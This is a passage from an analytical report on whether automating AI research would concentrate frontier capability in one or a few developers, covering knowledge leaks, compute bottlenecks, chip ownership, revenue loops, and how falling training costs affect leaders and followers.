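Even the fast leak does not permanently remove the danger of a growing gap. The leader's growth rate has risen to 4 per year by then, and 0.25 × 4 equals the leak rate of 1. If growth accelerated further while the leak rate stayed the same, the gap would start to widen again. A follower that relies on papers, departing staff and imitation therefore needs these to speed up along with the leader's research. That is plausible if AI systems can do the copying themselves, but much less so if the follower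 has to wait for people to change jobs.

Leaks between developers can also speed up the leader's research. Burtsev compares how much each improvement adds to later research with how much harder later research becomes, and calls the result a reproduction number. When it is above 1, improvements multiply from one round to the next. For example, two developers whose improvements each have a reproduction number of 0.8 inside their own company could not sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the total is 1.1, and they accelerate together.

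Burtsev simulates both arrangements with three developers. In the closed case, the leader is exactly at the threshold and the other two are below it. The three exchange little, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In the open case, each developer is below the threshold on its own, but they exchange a great deal and the network as a whole exceeds it. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from broadly competent AI to AI far beyond that level, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group, even though Burtsev gives the open group 20% less research effort. He chose these parameters for illustration, so the years are not forecasts.

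The result still complicates the case for concentration. Premise 3 is easier to satisfy for an industry that shares its ideas than for a single company, but premise 4 rules out sharing. A leader that shuts itself off stops followers from using its gains and also loses whatever it would have learned from them. It can do without their ideas if its own loop is strong enough, but otherwise secrecy might preserve its lead while slowing the research that was supposed to make the lead grow.

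## Whether computing power keeps the frontier small

A follower could learn every method the leader uses and still lack the chips to apply them. A shortage of chips could also hold back the leader, because even the best AI researchers have to test their ideas. How much researchers need experiments therefore affects how many developers can stay at the frontier. It is also the main unknown behind the conflicting estimates of r.

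### Researchers and experiments

Automated research uses compute mainly to run the AI researchers as they read, plan and write code, and to run the experiments they propose. Training the finished model also takes compute, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and about 90% for experiments. They found no data on how much any developer spends on running AI researchers.

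When people did all the research, companies spent money on salaries for researchers and on chips for experiments. Under full automation, AI researchers and their experiments use the same stock of chips, so adding AI researchers makes sense only if they can achieve something without a matching increase in experiments.

Extra researchers may be able to compensate for a shortage of chips. A careful researcher may work out in advance that an idea will fail, or find a small test that gives the same answer as a large one. Labour and experiments are then substitutes, meaning that more of one makes up for a lack of the other. But if every promising idea needs a large test, they are complements, and extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

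Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe both possibilities with a standard formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to contribute anything.

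If a laboratory adds AI researchers but keeps its experimental compute constant, and the two inputs have equal weights, its research effort grows as follows:

| Increase in AI researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 2.00 times |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the laboratory's effort.

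The condition for an accelerating feedback loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the benefit feeds back into research, so with a two-thirds weight on compute, r would have to exceed 3. (Ho and Whitfill make an equivalent adjustment by cutting every estimate of r to a third.) If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion alone.

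### Evidence from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives σ. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

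They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the newest models, and those models keep growing. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a full training run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept devoting more of their budgets to compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments appear to be nearly perfect complements.

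The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are too limited to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at all four companies, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI's experiments took nine times as much compute as its final runs in the same year, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade, though a wrong but constant ratio would matter little. A year later, both were among the economists who called these findings inconclusive in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the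 evidence on compute as mixed.

The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably hold at full size, the chips for one full-size experiment can run a thousand useful small ones. A fixed advantage of this kind would only postpone the computing bottleneck, but AI researchers that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments would continually ease it.

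### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked more directly at how much compute earlier discoveries had used. He listed 36 techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each technique, he added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

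Many of the totals are small. The researchers who introduced the Transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips.

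Barnett then calculated how many of the techniques researchers could have found under a cap on compute. They could have found about half if limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and also about half if limited to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to do so in rival states.

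The cost of discovery is rising, though. Excluding techniques that took negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop a new technique has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost has nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, developing the median technique of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Renting that many for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $22 million, which most university groups can't afford but a well-funded start-up can.

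Barnett's totals cover only the published experiments behind techniques that worked. They leave out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and closed companies' unpublished work. Someone with eight H100s could have found half of these techniques if they had known in advance which experiments to run, but nobody does. The study is better evidence that a small laboratory can contribute ideas than that it can keep up with a company running many experiments at once.

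### A model with experiments as the only input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if experiments are the whole bottleneck. They use the same growth model as before but replace labour with experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

If compute grows steadily, software efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute. Capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, so its growth rate is also proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people.

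They checked this against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each use the same methods at different sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate, as their forecasting model requires. They then applied it to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. This slowdown moves the forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays the forecast for 80% reliability by seven years.

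Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a runaway software loop won't happen, so their forecast cannot help decide whether one is possible. Recent events also fit their model rather poorly. The length of tasks AI can complete has been growing faster than before, yet OpenAI's compute grew by about the same factor in 2024 and 2025, and a smaller share of it went to research in 2025. Something other than chips seems to have contributed to the faster growth, though one company's compute is weak evidence about a whole industry.

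### Whether better judgement saves experiments

Good judgement about which experiments to run could be part of the explanation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each AI system had one H100 for up to 40 hours. It wrote no code itself but described each experiment in words to a separate coding agent, which ran it and reported the result. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent and had the same budget. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI system with the best human attempt at each task.

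Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average human run.

These results favour substitution, since better thinking reduced the chip time needed. To isolate the effect, Jaffe and Sherburn also held the model constant, making an earlier one, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute, though the uncertainty range includes no gain.

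By the reported figures, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run and saved about 11 hours of time on one chip, worth only $28. But if each experiment used a thousand chips, the same 11 hours would be worth about $28,000, and the thinking might cost little more than before. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to replace their largest experiments with thinking.

The evidence is also weakest for large experiments. Every task in TasteVal fits on one chip and comes with quick, reliable scoring, which real frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The quality of models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. None of 540 submissions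 from AI systems contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

Researchers could avoid some large tests if models could predict the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the maximum that random variation allows.

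The effect on concentration depends on who has the model. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5, so a leader and a follower may both get the 2.3-fold gain and need fewer chips for the same results, which leaves their relative positions unchanged. But suppose a leader uses its newest model internally for six months before releasing it. If the three-month doubling continued, the model's better judgement would let the leader get equally good results from its experiments in a quarter of the time its rivals needed on the same hardware.

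### Who has the chips

Epoch AI (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of an H100. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives these estimates for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
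| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The largest of these is less than three times the smallest, so no developer was far ahead of all the others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five developers for probably less than half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, and image and video models used much of the rest.

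Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from such companies. Renting lets a developer reach the frontier without building a data centre, but it also gives a few owners influence over which developers get there.

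The largest sites have grown even faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, the record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to about 760,000 in May 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI have all held it. At that rate, the computing power a newcomer would need to match the biggest site more than triples each year.

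China shows how far behind in computing power a large and determined competitor can be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then estimated that the Huawei chips needed to fill them would amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

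The main constraint is chips, rather than power or buildings. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less capable. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that these differences together give Nvidia's chips roughly 25 times the total compute of Huawei's.

Comparing single sites understates what Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts China's access to foreign cloud compute at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Russian-language article is based on a report in the South China Morning Post. If these figures are right, China rents a large part of its AI compute from foreign providers and could lose it if those providers' governments changed their policies.

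### How revenue buys the next model

A developer with a more capable model attracts more customers, spends the revenue on more compute, and trains a still better model. In Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, this loop can drive acceleration even without better algorithms. It does so if 1% more training compute and data leads to a model that earns more than 1% more revenue, and the developer reinvests the proceeds.

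The loop between revenue and computing power was already strong in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic did not have enough chips to meet demand, so it agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor with spare capacity, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

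High fixed costs reinforce the leaders' advantage. Developing a model costs the same whether one person uses it or a hundred million do. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a model, and the first has 100 million paying customers while the second has 10 million. Development costs the first $100 per customer and the second $1,000. The first can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model. A growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more developers, because the leaders can spend more on each model, which raises the cost of keeping up.

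The biggest seller will not necessarily win, however. Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue, investors can fund losses for years, and governments may pay for a national developer regardless of profit. Gaining customers also leaves fewer chips for research until new ones arrive. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its products, a larger share than in 2024.

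Without enough chips, a developer cannot turn demand for its current model into revenue to buy compute for the next one. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model, to save compute for existing ones. Turning away paying customers left Moonshot with less revenue to spend on compute for its next model.

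The leading companies will eventually run short of compute too. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Continued fourfold growth would require investment in AI hardware to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

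Newcomers would feel the shortage well before then. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of using an AI chip had already risen by about 30% that year. A company with $30 billion in revenue can absorb that increase more easily than a start-up that depends on its last round of funding.

### How many developers each answer allows

The table shows the ratio of a leader's research effort to that of a newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's experimental compute. The ratios come from the earlier formula, assuming the leader has 100 units of experimental compute and 10,000 units of AI labour.

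| The newcomer's AI labour | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the leader's | 1.2 times | 99 times |
| A hundredth of the leader's | 100 times | 100 times |

If labour and experiments are substitutes, the newcomer can nearly match the leader's research with very few chips for experiments, but only if it gets AI labour from somewhere else. AI researchers also run on chips, so a newcomer that has to run them on its own small stock remains a hundred times behind. Substitution therefore doesn't determine the number of developers. Many could stay close to the frontier if good AI researchers are cheap to run or rent. But if the leader keeps the best ones to itself and r is above 1, there may be only one or two developers at the frontier, because the leader's growing AI workforce can keep speeding up its research.

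If AI research needs both researchers and computing power, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, that suggests a small group of frontier developers. The leader cannot pull away by adding AI researchers, since they would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, so other developers with comparable computing power can stay close. About five US developers were in that position at the end of 2025. The group may shrink if revenue from AI pays for more computing power at the leading companies, and it may grow if governments, in China or elsewhere, fund more developers. Newcomers without chips remain outside the group, however capable their AI researchers are.

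In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a compute bottleneck can slow the leader without helping newcomers catch up. If two isolated developers have equally good methods, one has a quarter of the other's compute, and both quadruple their compute every year, the follower is always one year behind. If a chip shortage then slows both to doubling every year, the leader progresses half as fast, but the follower still has a quarter of the leader's compute and now needs two years to reach the leader's present amount. Once both have adjusted, the capability gap is the same as before, but the follower is two years behind instead of one.

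## What cheaper training does for leaders and for followers

A chip shortage keeps a follower away from the frontier only while the capability it wants takes many chips to produce. Better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and the chips themselves get cheaper. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and ask who gains when training gets cheaper. They use a model to explain how AI can spread to many more developers while the same few stay in front.

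### One improvement with two effects

The model turns money into performance in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, where *h* depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce an AI model with performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* depends on the methods of the day. Together,

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys better performance each year. Performance means a directly measurable result, such as how well a language model predicts text. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, the abilities to solve real problems, which may appear abruptly as performance rises.

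The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that any fixed budget, from the smallest to the largest, buys more performance.

Pilz and colleagues then describe how a new capability, X, reaches three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI into their products, can spend a good deal but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors include academics, hobbyists and small collaborations. At first, nobody can train a model with X. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after a second the secondary actor can, and after a third an individual can. By then, the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the individual can't afford. More actors gain X over time, but they get the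 next capability in the same order.

### Thresholds, ceilings and contests

The value of the leader's remaining advantage depends on what people want from the model. Some uses require a minimum level of capability. A language model that can't write coherent sentences is useless as a chatbot, but a slightly better one may support a whole industry. The first developer to reach the required level has little or no competition until efficiency gains let others reach it too.

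In other uses, performance has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost no accuracy. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, the access effect continues and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that the leader may still keep its customers, for example because it has built its model into products that people already use.

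Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring about the same convergence in general-purpose AI, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially faster than everyone else's. All three also contributed to a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the result depends on the measure. It proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, and assuming its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

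It can be hard to decide which measure matters, because the gap between leader and follower in the same skill can look small on one measure and large on another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a language model needs roughly 90 times as much training compute to halve its error rate. A leader that kept about 100 times a follower's compute would therefore keep making about half as many errors. Suppose the follower gets 10% of steps wrong and the leader 5%, and some years later these rates have fallen to 2% and 1%. On a test scored out of 100, the follower has almost caught up. But on a task with 100 steps, where a single error ruins the result, the follower succeeds 13% of the time and the leader 37%. Score ceilings are a good reason to expect followers to catch up on short, well-defined tasks, but a much weaker reason to expect it in AI research, where projects are long and errors accumulate.

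In zero-sum competition, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a legal argument only has to beat the opposing one. Leaders could keep dominating such fields even after their measured advantage has nearly disappeared.

### Rising budgets and secret methods

The basic model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Followers do better without the last assumption, because they can rent access to a leader's model, download it if the leader publishes it, or copy from it.

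Dropping the assumption that training budgets stay constant helps leaders. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A follower on a constant budget gains only from the performance effect, while a leader gains from both that effect and a growing budget.

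Secrecy is a bigger problem for the model, because the two effects no longer come from the same improvement. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. When methods are secret, the leader's performance depends on everything it knows, but the follower's costs depend only on what has got out. If the leader's private methods improve faster than public ones, the gap widens even if budgets stay constant. If nothing gets out and followers discover nothing themselves, they benefit only from cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that automated researchers could widen the gap further.

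Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much efficiency varies between developers. They collected 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 and separated the effect of compute on test scores from the effects of shared progress and of the developer. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as the small developers used as the baseline. Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest advantages, not the makers of the top-scoring models. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

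Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. This fits the basic model well, since better methods made old capabilities cheaper to reach, while new capabilities came from greater spending. But Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute behind closed models, and they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their finding that secret methods mattered little at the frontier may not hold for newer systems.

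### How fast training costs fall

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a given capability takes each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the central figure at about sixfold. They first combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Then they assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

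where *b* stands for the quality of the methods and *k* for how much extra compute helps. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or nearly six.

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first two generations give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but the third gives twentyfold. Across all three, the plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

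A forum analysis took a more direct approach. For each level of a capability index, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

A critic replied that two models trained with excessive compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high and made later gains look larger than they were. The author recalculated without them and got the same median and an average of 44, and the critic accepted that they were not the main cause. The method is still fragile. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year. Newer models may also have trained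 more on the kinds of questions in the tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

Epoch AI's review of the evidence gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a much lower figure, about 2.5-fold, although the main estimate concerns the compute for running models rather than training them. This disagreement also affects the argument that a research lead compounds, because in Tadepalli's simulations the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI software could sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs together.

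### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up efficiency is the rate at which an existing capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Frontier efficiency is how much new methods advance a leading developer's capabilities if its compute stays the same. The forum analysis measured catch-up efficiency. Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring frontier efficiency, since they tracked the most capable models and excluded those they knew to be distilled. When they tracked the most efficient models instead, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

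Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is possible and often has a rough idea of how the leader reached it. It can also train its own model to imitate the leader's, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that an existing model already has, so the leader cannot use it to advance the frontier in the same way.

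For this reason, a catch-up rate of 16-fold or 60-fold is no evidence that the frontier is moving that quickly. Forecasts based on a frontier rate of sixfold may also underestimate how soon followers will reach today's best models.

### A company with 1% of the leader's budget

Suppose a company can afford 1% of the compute that the leader uses for training, and its budget never grows. It can reach today's frontier once training methods are 100 times as efficient. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, this takes ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. If automated research doubles the pace, efficiency improves 36-fold a year and the wait is about 1.3 years. Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait a little. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing power per dollar roughly every two years, which would reduce the 2.6 years to 2.2.

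The wait depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2.0 years |
| Forum analysis, median | 16 times | 1.7 years |
| Forum analysis, weighted average | about 60 times | 1.1 years |

The leader will also have advanced by the day the company reaches today's frontier, and the next table shows how far. Effective compute is the amount of compute that today's methods would need for the same result. The last column converts the leader's advantage into points on the scale of Ho and colleagues, where 0.9 points separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.

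| Efficiency gains and the leader's compute | Wait | Leader's effective compute, relative to today's frontier | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 6 times a year, constant compute | 2.6 years | 100 times | 0.8 |
| Both gain 36 times a year, constant compute | 1.3 years | 100 times | 0.8 |
| Both gain 6 times a year, leader's compute grows fivefold a year | 2.6 years | 6,300 times | 1.5 |
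| Both gain 36 times a year, leader's compute grows fivefold a year | 1.3 years | 790 times | 1.1 |
| Leader gains 36 times a year, company 6 times, constant compute | 2.6 years | 10,000 times | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, faster progress halves the company's lag but leaves the capability gap unchanged, provided both sides share the gains. Rising budgets widen the gap. The gap is smaller in the fourth row than in the third only because the leader has had less time to add compute. In the last row, budgets are constant but the leader keeps the benefits of automated research to itself, and the gap is about as large as it would be if compute grew fivefold every year.

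Fast catch-up could change this. If the company's efficiency improves 16-fold a year and the leader's sixfold, and neither adds compute, the company reaches today's frontier after 1.7 years. The leader is then only about 20 times ahead in effective compute, instead of 100. But if the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, its effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and it is about 280 times ahead by then. A follower on a constant budget therefore gains on such a leader only if its efficiency improves more than 30-fold a year. Of the two forum estimates, 60-fold would be enough and 16-fold would not. Followers usually raise their budgets too, which lowers the rate they need.

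What the company can do with its new model also depends on what the leader's model can do by then. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many different tasks, and more AI labour on some of them only partly makes up for a lack of progress on the others. Cheap copies of a model help only with tasks that it can do at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can never exceed

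*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is what the human researchers would produce alone and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. A company whose model can do 80% of the tasks can then multiply its staff's output by at most 62, however many copies it runs. For a leader whose model can do 90%, the limit is 366. Neither would get close to these limits without enormous amounts of compute, but they show why running last year's best model very cheaply may not be enough to keep up in research.

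### Innovations that pay off at large scale

All these calculations assume that a new method helps large and small training runs in the same proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important methods do not. They trained small language models with and without well-known innovations and measured how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together they increased training efficiency less than tenfold.

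The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach one level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolation to the large training runs of 2023 suggests that switching to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, cut it by a further factor of 3.7.

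Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. These two changes produced 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. For very small training runs, of about 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a decade.

Two developers can therefore benefit unequally from the same paper. Suppose a new method makes training 5 times as efficient on the small company's budget and 20 times as efficient on the leader's. If the company has 1 unit of compute and the leader has 100, they can now do training that would have taken 5 and 2,000 units with the old method. The leader's advantage has grown from 100-fold to 400-fold, even though neither kept anything secret. If the method had made training 20 times as efficient for both, the advantage would have stayed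 at 100-fold.

Measured algorithmic progress can also overstate the gains for a developer on a fixed budget, because some of it may come from building bigger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post from February 2026, describes a hypothetical in which developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger models. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with size, a standard analysis would show steady algorithmic progress for years without any new inventions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test for this effect. If it inflates their sixfold figure, a company that stays at 1% would wait longer than 2.6 years.

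The post also describes nanochat, a small project that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 seven years earlier. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. This is well below sixfold, but one old model is weak evidence about today's frontier.

The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' study had only about 29 million parameters, so applying its conclusions to large models requires extrapolating over roughly five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes. The study also stops in 2023 and does not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of recent progress. Better data could help small developers as much as large ones, if the small developers can get it.

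A company with 1% of the leader's budget would still get most of the gains that the Transformer brings at scale. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations, and 1% of that is 10^24, far more than the 2023 training runs in the reconstruction. University groups and hobbyists miss out, as would any company too small to benefit from the next innovation that depends on scale.

Small developers may also have trouble finding that innovation. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that showed little benefit in the small models of 2019 and became important only as models grew. A developer who tested it on a few chips might reasonably have dropped it. Davidson, who has co-written estimates of r, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even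 though few experiments are as large as the biggest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

Barnett's study of past techniques partly supports Davidson. The inventors of the Transformer needed only one machine with eight chips to develop it, but they needed much larger machines to find out how much it helped. Automated researchers could help small developers most with improvements that appear at any scale, because those can be tested with little compute. Josephson's team combined three such improvements in a small version of GPT-2 and made training about 3.5 times as efficient. They estimated the Transformer's gain at large scale at 10 to 50 times.

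## Copying through distillation and open weights, and how leaders can limit it

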